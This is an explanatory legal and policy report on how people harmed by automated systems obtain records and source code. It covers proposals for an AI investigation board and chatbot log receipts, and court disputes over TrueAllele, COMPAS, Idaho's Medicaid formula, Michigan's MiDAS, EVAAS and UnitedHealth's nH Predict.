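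### An investigation board for AI

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modelled partly on the NTSB. The idea is attractive because the Tempe investigation showed how much investigators can explain when a company must open its records and its engineers must answer questions. A board could also compare incidents at different companies, which is hard to do in a single lawsuit.

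The US has already tried something similar for software. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, brought officials and industry experts together to study major security failures. Its 2024 report on the theft of government emails from Microsoft's systems was detailed and highly critical. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some members worked for companies in the same market. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025. An AI board would need subpoena powers and a legal basis that an administration could not remove so easily.

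The board would also have to choose its cases carefully. Plane crashes are obvious and rare, but harm from AI may be spread over thousands of refused loans, or may involve a private conversation that nobody reports. Even with every log, the board might be unable to say how much a chatbot contributed to a suicide, because much of the cause lies outside the machine. It could more easily establish what the system did, which safeguards failed and what the company had known. Ezell and colleagues' inventory for AI agents is a sensible list of records to request.

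An AI investigation board should not copy the NTSB's party rules unchanged. A family shut out of a car crash investigation can still hire someone to examine the wreck, but after a death involving a chatbot, the company may have the only complete record. Excluding the family's expert would then leave the company as the only interested party able to check the board's facts. The board could keep its conclusions out of damages suits but preserve the underlying records for both sides and publish its factual reports early.

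### A recorder without a box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" that would record a robot's sensor data and decisions for later investigation. This is harder to do for a chatbot, because the system runs in a data centre and the user has only a phone or a browser. A rule requiring chatbots to have a recorder would have to replace several things that a physical device provides.

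The first is a fixed list of what companies must record, which a regulator could base on the inventory by Ezell and colleagues. Without such a list, each company decides what to record, and a claimant learns what is missing only after the harm.

A car's recorder also has a clear trigger, because a crash produces a sudden change in speed. Software rarely has an equivalent. A rule could require a company to stop deleting records when its system flags a serious threat, when it bans an account for violence, or when it learns of a death. These triggers would miss some cases. They would also preserve the private conversations of people who were never in danger, so the saved records should stay locked unless somebody makes a claim.

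Possession is the hardest thing to replace, because a company can change, lose or delete a log on its own server. One partial solution is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. The company could calculate a hash of each session's log and send the hash to the user's device or an independent registry. In a later dispute, an expert could recalculate the hash from the log the company produced and check whether it matched.

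A matching hash shows that the log has not changed since the company created the original hash. It can't show that the log was complete, so somebody would still have to audit the recording software. A hash also can't restore a deleted log, but it would prove that the log had existed, and the company would then have to explain why it was missing.

The confirmation message in McGee's car served much the same purpose. Tesla had concluded that the car never sent a snapshot, but its servers' reply, saved in a computer that the police had kept, proved that it had. Chatbot users could hold a similar receipt without storing anyone's conversations but their own. It would be cheap for companies to provide, although relatives would still need to get into the dead person's phone to find it.

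## Trade secrets in criminal cases: DNA-analysis and risk-scoring software

In a criminal case, the defendant is often the one who needs evidence about a computer system, and may go to prison partly because the prosecution relied on its output. A private company usually owns the software and treats its workings as a trade secret. Much of the American case law concerns TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. Defendants ask for its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, for much the same reason that someone harmed by a chatbot might need the model's weights.

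### From a mixed sample to a ratio

A forensic laboratory reads DNA at a standard set of locations. At each one, a person has two variants, one from each parent. If a sample comes from a single person, an analyst can compare its variants directly with the suspect's. A sample from a gun that several people have handled contains a mixture of their variants, and it may be impossible to tell which ones came from the same person. In a small sample, some variants fail to show up (drop-out), and stray DNA may add others.

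TrueAllele models how such a mixture could have arisen and calculates a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the laboratory's data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability of the same data if an unrelated person contributed instead. A ratio above 1 counts against the suspect, and one below 1 counts in the suspect's favour.

A simplified example shows how much the result depends on the program's assumptions. Suppose a sample contains one person's DNA and shows a single variant at a certain location. This variant makes up 10% of all copies in the population. The suspect has that variant and a different one, so if he left the sample, the second variant must have dropped out. If the program assumes that each variant has a 10% chance of dropping out, the probability of this result is 9% if the suspect left the sample and about 2.6% if a random person did, a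 ratio of 3.4. With an assumed drop-out rate of 2%, the probabilities are about 1.96% and 1.35%, and the ratio is only 1.4. The program multiplies the ratios from separate locations, so ten locations like this one would give a combined ratio of about 240,000 under the first assumption and 41 under the second.

No measurement can settle which likelihood ratio is right, because a ratio expresses uncertainty under a particular model and has no true value to check it against, whereas a technician can check a breathalyser against a blood test. Developers can still find bad programs by testing them on mixtures from known people and by checking their ratios in bulk. A sound program should give a ratio of 1,000 or more to no more than one in 1,000 people who did not contribute to the sample. Passing these tests doesn't confirm the ratio for a particular crime sample.

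The ratio is also not the probability that the suspect left the DNA. If 100,000 other people could have left a sample and one in 10,000 of them would match it, about ten would match by chance.

### Chubbs: the published method was enough

In 2012 California prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with murdering a 17-year-old girl in Long Beach in 1977. A laboratory had matched his DNA to a sample from her body and estimated that about one in 10,000 African Americans like Chubbs would match. Prosecutors then sent the evidence to Cybergenetics, which reported that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer said that DNA was the only evidence against him and asked for the source code of the company's software, so that she could question its founder, Mark Perlin, about the difference between the two figures.

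In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), usually known as *Chubbs*, the trial judge ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's source code under a protective order. When the prosecution refused, he excluded the program's results. The California Court of Appeal reversed him, holding that a defendant must first show specifically that the trade secret is relevant and necessary to the defence. Chubbs's expert had declared that examining the code was the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but had not explained how he would use it. The defence already had patent documents, published articles and operating manuals, and Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, had offered to run a limited set of the defence's own data through the program.

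It is reasonable to ask an expert to explain a request for source code, but an expert who has never seen the code can hardly say where its faults are. A description of the method is no substitute. As Cen and colleagues point out, many different programs can fit the same published method, and details such as a threshold can change the result.

Cybergenetics (2022) later listed the ratios that other software gave for the Chubbs data. The table converts some of them from logarithms.

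| Software | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| LRmix | 5.4 billion |
| Lab Retriever | 1.6 trillion |
| likeLTD, version 4 | 720 trillion |
| STRmix | 25 quadrillion |
| EuroForMix | 95 quadrillion |
| likeLTD, version 6 | 1.2 quintillion |
| TrueAllele | 1.6 quintillion |

All of these ratios strongly favour the prosecution, which supports Cybergenetics' view that the match was real. But the highest is about 300 million times the lowest, and the ratio from likeLTD rose more than 1,600-fold between versions. A jury that hears "1.6 quintillion" should know that the figure depends heavily on the program's design. No jury heard it, because Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016. He was sentenced to seven years and eight months.

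### Pickett: access under a protective order

In April 2017 two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program, linked one of the suspects, Corey Pickett, to a revolver and a ski mask that police found along his escape route. Because no New Jersey court had yet ruled on the program, the trial judge had to apply the *Frye* test, which requires a scientific method to be generally accepted in its field. The defence asked for the source code before questioning Mark Perlin, the program's creator, and the judge refused.

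The Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). The judges accepted that the published method might be sound, but wanted to know whether the code carried it out correctly. They also counted computer science among the fields whose acceptance mattered, so approval by DNA specialists was not enough.

The defence had prepared its request much better than Chubbs's lawyer had. Its expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, had already reviewed the code of two other DNA programs. In a 24-page declaration, he listed the design documents, test records and bug reports he needed and explained how engineers use them. The two courts therefore reached different conclusions partly because they had different evidence. A claimant who wants internal records from an AI company should have an expert draft a similar declaration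 before requesting them.

The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies, seven in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin had written six of the seven and had given professional guidance for the other. A developer's tests have some value, since he knows the program best and has good reason to find its faults before a competitor does. But he also profits when courts accept it, and journal reviewers normally assess a paper without inspecting the software. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had recommended in 2016 that groups unconnected with the developers evaluate such programs.

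Upturn, a non-profit that studies technology and justice, told the court that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than all the studies. A change to the code can introduce an error that earlier tests could not have caught. One remedy is to run the old test samples through each new version, and a defendant can ask for those results without asking for any code.

By then, 18 courts had refused to order independent review of TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges called this line of rulings a "house of cards". Many of the rulings relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, *Commonwealth v. Foley*, in which the judges cited two studies without mentioning that Perlin took part in both.

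### Terms that defeat an inspection

Cybergenetics had first proposed letting Pickett's expert view the code on an isolated computer, at a time and place the company chose, under supervision and constant video recording. He could have taken only handwritten notes and would have had to hand them over. Breaking these terms would have brought an automatic $1 million penalty.

After long negotiations, the prosecution offered to host the inspection at its office and let the expert keep his notes. It still insisted that he write them by hand and work under supervision. It also wanted automatic liability of $1 million for any mishandling of the material, even through negligence. The defence would have had to buy $3 million of liability insurance and accept the jurisdiction of Pennsylvania's courts.

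TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and Perlin estimated that reading them at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. He offered this as a reason not to review the code, but the judges took it as proof that reading the code would be useless unless Adams could also run it. The proposed ban on email would also have kept Adams from consulting biologists and statisticians, and he doubted that any expert would accept the liability.

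The court compared these terms with the model protective order that the federal court in Northern California uses in patent suits, where the parties are often direct competitors. That order allows experts to print parts of the source code and imposes no automatic payment. The court also viewed the defence's draft favourably. It barred anyone with a commercial interest in competing software, kept the code on an isolated computer and allowed screenshots of relevant lines. A wilful breach could have led to civil and criminal sanctions.

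The judges left the final terms to the trial court. Based on their objections, a claimant can check whether any offer of inspection lets the expert run the system, copy relevant passages and talk to other specialists. With an offer that doesn't allow these things, the company may give up little but still be able to tell a judge that it has been transparent.

### What the New York code review found

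The best evidence for code review comes from the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. In 2016, a federal judge ordered the office to produce the code, and Adams examined it for the defence.

He found that the program removed a location from the calculation, without notifying the user, when the frequencies of the variants seen there added up to more than 0.97. The rule has some logic, because almost anyone's DNA would fit such a location. But it did not appear in the publications about the program or in its validation materials, and the programmers may have added it after a validation study. The medical examiner's office later phased the program out.

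The *Pickett* judges wrote that the software had overestimated the likelihood of guilt as a result. That can't be true of every sample, because removing a location raises the ratio only if that location favoured the suspect. The discrepancy matters even where the ratio barely changed, because courts had heard sworn testimony about a method the program did not follow.

People often confuse this finding with errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. The *Pickett* opinion is inconsistent about STRmix. In one passage the judges wrote that analysts discovered coding errors after a court forced STRmix's makers to reveal the code, but they later acknowledged that testing had found the errors first. They also wrote that STRmix had produced false results in 60 cases, but cited a newspaper report that the old and corrected ratios appeared to be the same.

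STRmix (2021) published a rebuttal of the briefs in *Pickett* within two weeks. Later, in *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (New Jersey Superior Court, 2025), prosecutors accused a computer scientist who had co-written one of those briefs of misleading the court about STRmix. The judge then refused to exclude the STRmix evidence. FST is therefore the stronger example for anyone seeking source code. The STRmix errors support the developers' claim that good testing can find faults, although the errors had been in the program for nearly three years.

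### What happened after Pickett

Prosecutors asked the New Jersey court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). The order does not appear to have led to any published review of TrueAllele's code.

*Pickett* influenced a federal case in Pittsburgh, *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2021). Ellis faced a gun charge, and The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that TrueAllele had linked him to DNA on the gun with a likelihood ratio of 21.4 trillion. Three weeks after *Pickett*, the judge followed its reasoning and ordered the code disclosed under a protective order. Defence experts then reviewed the code, but Ellis pleaded guilty and no higher court considered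 the disclosure order.

The limits of that review became clear in another gun case. In the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), the judges upheld the use of a TrueAllele ratio of 11.5 trillion without disclosure of the code. They applied the federal *Daubert* standard, which asks among other things whether a method can be tested. Anderson's lawyers had received a good deal of other material:

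- the algorithm behind the calculations
- a computer running TrueAllele
- about 27,000 DNA profiles from a university laboratory
- a log of changes to the code, including bug fixes
- results from five other companies' or researchers' programs, which gave similar ratios

This was more useful than what Chubbs had received, because the defence could run its own experiments. It could have tested whether the software gave high ratios to people who had not contributed to a known mixture. The judges concluded that a defendant with these tools did not need a "fishing expedition" through the code.

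Their treatment of error rates is less convincing. One study had found one false positive in every 20,000 comparisons. For Anderson's sample, the government's expert estimated an error rate of one in 146 trillion. He based this on the size of the ratio, so the estimate is valid only if the program calculated the ratio correctly.

A defence expert testified that software averages six errors per thousand lines, which would mean about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele. This figure is also weak evidence, because most bugs do not affect a program's main result and the defence did not identify one that did.

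One of the experts from *Ellis* also testified for Anderson. According to a footnote in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, he had wanted more access in *Ellis* than he received, and he named no specific fault found there that supported the defence's argument about errors. Anderson's lawyers had not asked the *Ellis* court to relax its protective order so that he could say more. The lack of a named fault is therefore only weak evidence in TrueAllele's favour. If protective orders let experts apply to use their findings in other cases, each new defendant would not have to start the examination again.

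The judges also held that only specialists in forensic DNA had to accept the method, whereas the *Pickett* judges had also included computer scientists. Perlin had helped write seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies, but the judges thought this mattered little because anonymous scientists had reviewed them.

Courts have usually sided with the developer. Cen and colleagues surveyed 24 disputes over TrueAllele's source code and found that courts declined to compel disclosure in 21. The pattern held under different standards for scientific evidence. This record is a good guide to a defendant's chances, but it is weaker evidence that the refusals were right, because many courts relied on *Foley*. Cybergenetics lists another refusal by a Georgia trial court in February 2026. Its *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts nine rulings by higher courts that upheld the program's reliability, including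 one from Louisiana's Supreme Court in 2025.

Defendants can sometimes get DNA evidence excluded without seeing the software's code. In a 2025 Minnesota case, a trial judge excluded a laboratory's interpretation of a five-person DNA mixture because it went beyond what the laboratory had validated, according to Forensic Resources' summary, *State v. Porter Memorandum and Order (MN 2025)* (2026). An expert can make this argument from the laboratory's own records alone, in far less time than a code review would take.

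### Loomis: a warning in place of access

Wisconsin's Supreme Court treated secrecy differently in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him saw a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending from a questionnaire and criminal record. The developer would not reveal how COMPAS weighted the answers.

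Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. Cen and colleagues explain that he lost because the court thought it sufficient that he could see and dispute his scores, check the answers that went into them, and rely on studies that had found the tool reasonably accurate. The court still required any pre-sentencing report with the scores to include a written warning to the judge that the method is proprietary, that the scores rest on data about groups, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that developers need to readjust it as populations change.

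Reasonable arguments support this compromise. A sentencing judge has other information about the defendant, and a risk score does not determine guilt. The warning also costs little and reaches every case, including those where the defence can't afford an expert.

But a judge who reads the warning learns only that the score might be wrong. The judge can't correct for an error without knowing whether this defendant's score is too high or too low, and by how much. The defendant can point out a wrong answer on the questionnaire, but can't show how much it affected the score.

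The law professor Rebecca Wexler has written about Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was denied parole despite an excellent record in prison. His COMPAS assessment contained a mistaken answer, and he could not find out how much it affected his score. Recalculating the score with the correct answer would have shown him the effect without exposing any code. Courts could require such a recalculation wherever they accept a warning in place of fuller access.

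### Should the privilege exist in criminal trials?

Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. Under her proposal, a judge could still reject irrelevant requests and impose a protective order, but the owner could not withhold relevant evidence merely because it was a trade secret. She considers the privilege a recent import from civil law. *Chubbs* fits that view, because the court took its test from a civil suit involving the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone.

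She also objects to the assumption that defendants and their lawyers can't keep secrets. In civil litigation, companies routinely show their source code to a competitor's experts. A murder defendant has no commercial use for DNA software, yet may face stricter terms of access than a rival firm would. A company that can refuse disclosure also has little reason to limit its secrecy claims to what it needs to protect.

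Developers argue that they need to protect their investment. Perlin told the *Chubbs* court that Cybergenetics had spent millions of dollars over 20 years on TrueAllele, which it licensed to laboratories for $60,000 or more. Source code is easy to copy, and at least ten other groups have built similar software. A single leak could therefore do lasting damage, and each new criminal case creates another chance of a leak. The worry about experts is also realistic, because a consultant who advised Chubbs's lawyer had helped to develop a similar program.

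Cybergenetics argues that scientists establish a program's reliability by running it on data, and that they can't test the text of its code in the same way. This is persuasive for ordinary faults, since a wrong result matters to a defendant whichever line of code produced it. It is less persuasive for a rule that applies only to unusual samples, as FST's did, because a tester who doesn't know about the rule may never try a sample that triggers it.

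The commercial argument for secrecy is weaker than the developers claim. The *Foley* judges wrote that nobody could market TrueAllele if it were free, but a defendant's expert who reads the code under a protective order does not get a free product to distribute. STRmix has remained a leading product even though its owners let defence experts inspect its code on request, according to their announcement on PR Newswire, *DC Court Rules STRmix Source Code Inspection Is Available, But Unnecessary*. Cybergenetics now says in a press release that it too provides confidential access to source code. In an earlier case, Perlin had refused access even when the defence offered to sign a protective order, as Natalie Ram recounts in *Innovating Criminal Justice* (2018).

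Wexler has the better argument when the prosecution introduces the software. The government chose the tool and could have made expert access a condition of buying it. If the owner still refuses access, the prosecution can do without the result, but the defendant can't opt out of the trial. The risk of copying justifies excluding experts who work on rival products and punishing deliberate leaks, but not barring everyone outside the company from examining the software.

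Congress has considered a similar rule. Representative Mark Takano of California introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019, 2021 and 2024. The bill would have barred the use of trade-secret privilege to keep evidence about forensic software from criminal defendants, and set federal testing standards for the software. None of the three versions became law.

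## Automated decisions on benefits, jobs and medical care

Civil plaintiffs who challenge automated decisions have sometimes obtained far more evidence than the criminal defendants who asked for TrueAllele's code. The fullest disclosure came in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action that adults with developmental disabilities filed against Idaho's health department in 2012.

### Idaho's budget formula

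The claimants received care through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. Idaho set each person's annual budget with a software tool, which had cut the claimants' budgets without explanation.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* sets out the simple calculation behind the 2011 to 2012 budget of one claimant, K.C. The tool started from a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her type of living situation, which brought the total to $30,167.94. It then made further additions and subtractions to reach her budget. Anyone with these numbers can see how much each answer raised or lowered it.

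Idaho at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a "trade secret", according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that brought the case. The court forced the state to reveal it early in the litigation. Cen and colleagues report that the claimants also obtained the data behind the formula, the weight of each variable, and every participant's inputs and results.

The claimants also asked for accuracy and bias tests, and learned that the department had never done any. Its lawyers had advised it to stop all testing and improvement work during the lawsuit. The advice is understandable, because a bad result would have helped the claimants, but it gave the department a legal reason not to find out whether its formula worked.

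The claimants' experts therefore had to assess the formula themselves. In March 2016 the court held the formula unconstitutional. The claimants' lawyer, Richard Eppink, told the ACLU that the court did so because the formula was "effectively producing arbitrary results for a large number of people". The judge ordered the state to overhaul the tool and test it regularly.

Access was easier here partly because an expert could check a sum of weighted answers without special computing equipment. The state had also built the tool itself, so the claimants did not have to get the formula from a software vendor. The legal claim helped too, because constitutional due process requires a state to give people notice and a fair chance to object before it takes away a benefit, and nobody can properly object to a secret calculation. The secrecy was therefore part of the violation, whereas in most lawsuits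 a formula is only evidence of some other wrong. European law deals with the same problem partly through a right to an explanation.

Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, the only outside company involved, did object. It held the copyright in a questionnaire that supplied much of the tool's input, and the department had kept participants from using the questionnaire in their appeals. The court ordered a plan to let participants see and present the relevant parts under a protective order. Idaho later considered a replacement questionnaire whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from reading the manual. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale ruled that an unconditional ban "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023).

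Full disclosure did not bring a quick remedy. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) reports that the state agreed to have a fair budget system ready by 2020, later received a final deadline of 2022, and still had not finished the system in 2024.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency also used fairly simple software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). It relied on logic trees, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), and automatically found claimants to have committed fraud if they failed to return a questionnaire. But the people it accused had much more trouble getting records than the claimants in Idaho, because the evidence was spread among several state agencies and contractors.

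MiDAS looked for discrepancies between what people had told the agency and what employers had reported. It sometimes did this by averaging a person's income over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the eight weeks for which she truthfully reported no income. MiDAS then posted a multiple-choice questionnaire to her online account, which she might not have opened since her benefits ended. If she picked the wrong answer or did not reply within ten days, the system marked her as having lied on purpose. The penalty could be four times the benefits she had received, and the state could take it from her wages and tax refunds.

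From October 2013 to August 2015, no human took part in these decisions. Cen and colleagues report that the state's Auditor General later reviewed more than 22,000 MiDAS fraud findings and that 93% involved no fraud. Courthouse News put the number of people wrongly accused at 20,000 or more. No individual could have calculated the 93% rate, since each person saw only one case. A federal appeals court later relied on it when it let the claimants' due process claim go ahead.

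### Getting records out of Michigan

Most of what is known about the dispute over the records comes from *Cahoo v. SAS*, a federal suit against three contractors and several state officials. Cen and colleagues attribute the main requests to the claimants, but in the two 2019 rulings described below, the subpoenas came from FAST Enterprises, one of the contractors. FAST needed the state's records for its own defence and could afford to go to court for them. Claimants would not have that help in a case where all their opponents wanted the records kept secret.

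The agency at first refused to hand over the files of the five claimants and six other accused people, citing laws that keep unemployment records confidential. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected this argument in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Quash Subpoena and Ordering Compliance*. He wrote that a state confidentiality law cannot block evidence in a case about federal rights, and that federal rules allow disclosure in response to a subpoena. The claimants' lawyer had also said that all eleven people would consent to disclosure. Lawson called the estimated cost of about $8,000 "rather modest", divided it among the parties and put the files under a protective order. A later order gave the parties a list of about 44,000 affected people.

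The contractors claimed that the decision trees, business rules and technical documents were trade secrets. Cen and colleagues report that the court rejected this argument too. The filing they cite is a request to seal documents, so the contractors may mainly have wanted to keep the material from the public.

FAST also wanted emails, including those its own staff had written on state accounts. After eight months it had received 11. The state's technology department estimated that complying might cost more than $1 million, and the unemployment agency wanted $1.5 million just to check state employees' emails for privileged legal advice. Lawson ruled in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant FAST's Motion to Compel Compliance with Subpoena* that the agency could not charge anyone for that review, because the party doing it controls what it costs.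 He gave the state less than three weeks to produce the emails. If it had not finished checking them by then, it had to hand them over anyway and could reclaim privileged ones later. Lawson's approach is a good answer to many large cost estimates, because lawyers' time is often most of the cost.

The agency also argued that other departments held some of the mailboxes. FAST had addressed its subpoena to the State of Michigan, and Lawson called the attempt to treat each department separately "disingenuous". Claimants should likewise address their requests to the state rather than to a single department.

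The format caused another long dispute. The agency proposed opening each person's record in MiDAS, printing it screen by screen and scanning the pages. Opposing lawyers said that a single database query could export the same data. Lawson would not decide who was right without hearing from technical staff, but he said the agency could not use its control of the system to make the most laborious method the starting point. He later held that whoever controls the data must take the lead in proposing which terms to search for and whose files to search.

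The agency said that only one FAST employee's mailbox still existed. It had lost some in 2014, before the first of these lawsuits, and others in 2018, while its staff were under instructions to preserve records. Lawson accepted that the agency could not produce mailboxes that no longer existed. He let the defendants question a state technology official under oath about how, when and why the mailboxes disappeared, and whether anyone could recover them.

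The claimants then lost their expert, Christian Sandvig, who would have testified that MiDAS was biased and produced predetermined results. They had first said they would not use him, then named him only to rebut the defendants' experts, and had not supplied the full report the rules require. The defendants had called mostly fact witnesses, which left him little to rebut. Lawson excluded him in March 2021 because his opinions belonged in the claimants' main case, not because of secrecy. Claimants who win access to a system can still be barred from presenting expert evidence about it if they miss a procedural step.

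Some of the disclosed files did not help the claimants. The four who remained in the suit had said they did not see or receive the questionnaires and notices. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) shows that someone had checked Patti Jo Cahoo's account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud findings. The logs did not end Cahoo's case, because Judge Lawson thought a jury could infer that the notices had influenced her even if she no longer remembered them.

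It also remained unclear which contractor had done what. SAS Institute left the case after the court found that its software had played no part in the claimants' injuries, according to the company's law firm (BSP, 2020). A state manager testified that FAST staff had helped to draft the forms, but two other officials denied it. Before suing a contractor, a claimant should try to get the contract and the project records, which show who was responsible for each part.

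The claimants in *Cahoo* failed to win class status, and four claimants settled for $180,000 (InsuranceNewsNet, *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*). A separate state suit, *Bauserman*, settled for $20 million, covering about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

### Code without the other teachers' scores

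Houston's school district used scores from a program called EVAAS to decide on teachers' bonuses and dismissals. The program, supplied by SAS Institute, estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The teachers' union sued. SAS treated the code as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district.

The union's expert eventually got part of the code under a protective order, which was much more than any teacher had, but he still could not reproduce a single score. EVAAS calculated all the scores together and compared them with a statewide average, so he would have needed the test histories of many other teachers' pupils. Suppose one teacher's pupils gain five points and the average gain is four. If correcting other teachers' records raises the average to six, she drops from above average to below it without any change in her own results. The district acknowledged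 that fixing one score could mean recalculating everyone's.

For a system that ranks people against one another, the data may matter more than the source code, which claimants often request because it sounds like the most complete form of access. Before the request is made, an expert should check whether the code alone would be enough to recalculate the result.

In 2017 the judge decided not to order further disclosure. He wrote that if a public body bases important employment decisions on a secret algorithm that denies due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. Overturning the policy avoids a dispute over access to the code and protects teachers in future. It does less for someone who has already lost a job and needs to prove that the score was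 wrong, and it does not help someone harmed by a private company that has no duty of due process.

### "A person made the decision"

Houston also argued that EVAAS was only one part of a wider evaluation and that school principals had the final say. Many organisations use this defence to resist disclosure, arguing that the software's inner workings are irrelevant if a person made the decision.

That is sometimes true. An official who reads a whole file and gives reasons can be wrong or biased, but examining the program that displayed the file may not show why. Houston's version of the claim failed because the district's own records contradicted it. The school board had set a goal of removing 85% of the teachers rated ineffective, and it judged principals partly on whether they met such targets.

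The defence succeeded in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024). Canada's immigration department had refused a study permit using Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that lets officers view many applications at once and provides ready-made reasons for refusal. The applicants argued that the layout had constrained the officer's judgement. They asked for the spreadsheets, the officer's working notes and any risk score from a related program.

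The court refused the applicants' entire request. The judge accepted the department's description of Chinook as a way of displaying information. No risk score existed for these applicants, the notes were marginally relevant at most, and the spreadsheets only rearranged information already in the main file. The department also deleted all of Chinook's output daily. The judge said this "may not reflect best practice" but did not order the department to stop.

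The ruling on the risk score seems sound, but the ruling on the spreadsheets is weaker. The question was what the officer had seen, and the main file cannot show whether the spreadsheet cut off or left out something important. The ready-made reasons could matter too. An officer who finds the evidence insufficient can refuse without contacting the applicant, but one who suspects the applicant of lying must contact them first. In another case that year, *Jahanian v. Canada*, lawyers argued that Chinook's wording might steer officers towards refusing for insufficient evidence. The court did not decide the point because the lawyers conceded that they had raised it too late.

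In an American housing case, CoreLogic's CrimSAFE program showed a landlord's staff only that it had found "Record(s)" on an applicant, Mikhail Arroyo, because the landlord had chosen to hide the details from them. The record was a dropped shoplifting charge. Staff who saw only that a record existed had very little basis for an independent judgement, but two courts still treated the landlord as the one who decided, and CoreLogic won without having to produce its matching logic.

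In *Huskey v. State Farm*, the defence also affects whether a large group can sue together. Two Black homeowners allege that the insurer's software subjects Black customers' claims to more scrutiny and delay. They cite a 2021 survey of about 800 policyholders, in which Black claimants were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. State Farm replies that employees handle claims individually. Under a 2011 Supreme Court ruling, *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, separate decisions by many managers are not enough to justify a class action, so the homeowners need to show that common software produced the results.

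But the judge had limited the first phase of discovery to identifying the tools. State Farm produced about 14,700 pages and confirmed that it used nearly two dozen. When the homeowners' lawyers asked what the tools were for or whether they could detect bias, State Farm's lawyers objected that the questions were outside the scope of that phase. State Farm then asked the court to decide, on this limited record, whether the case could be a class action. In June 2025 the court refused and ordered the second phase to proceed. The homeowners want each tool's inputs and outputs for every claim, which is the evidence most likely to show whether the software or the employees caused the delays.

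### Lokken and the 90% figure

Families are suing UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an elderly patient will need care after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, they say the company used these estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. An Optum spokesperson told the trade publication Becker's that the tool is not used to make coverage determinations (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

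The defence is weak here because UnitedHealth promised in its policies that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The main question in the contract claim is whether they did, so evidence about the tool's role is relevant. The families allege that managers told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length and dismissed employees who deviated. If that is true, a doctor's signature on a denial is weak evidence that the doctor made the decision.

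UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of discovery to whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases, and to allow wider discovery only if the families' claims survived that stage. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in her *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). She thought splitting the case would "create more problems than it would solve", and noted that the company had resisted discovery from the start. Her decision avoided the difficulty in *Huskey*, where the first stage left out the evidence needed to answer the question.

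On 9 March 2026, she ruled on the families' own requests in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). She granted them at least partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how it developed, approved and used nH Predict, and on whether it intended the tool to replace doctors' judgement. Cen and colleagues report that she refused the request for "data, rules, source code, and medical guidelines".

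UnitedHealth had 21 days to hand over the documents. Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* that the company obtained an extension to 29 April because it had tens of thousands of documents covering nearly a decade. In May it got another short extension, which the families did not oppose. On 21 May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the deadlines for discovery and class certification in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

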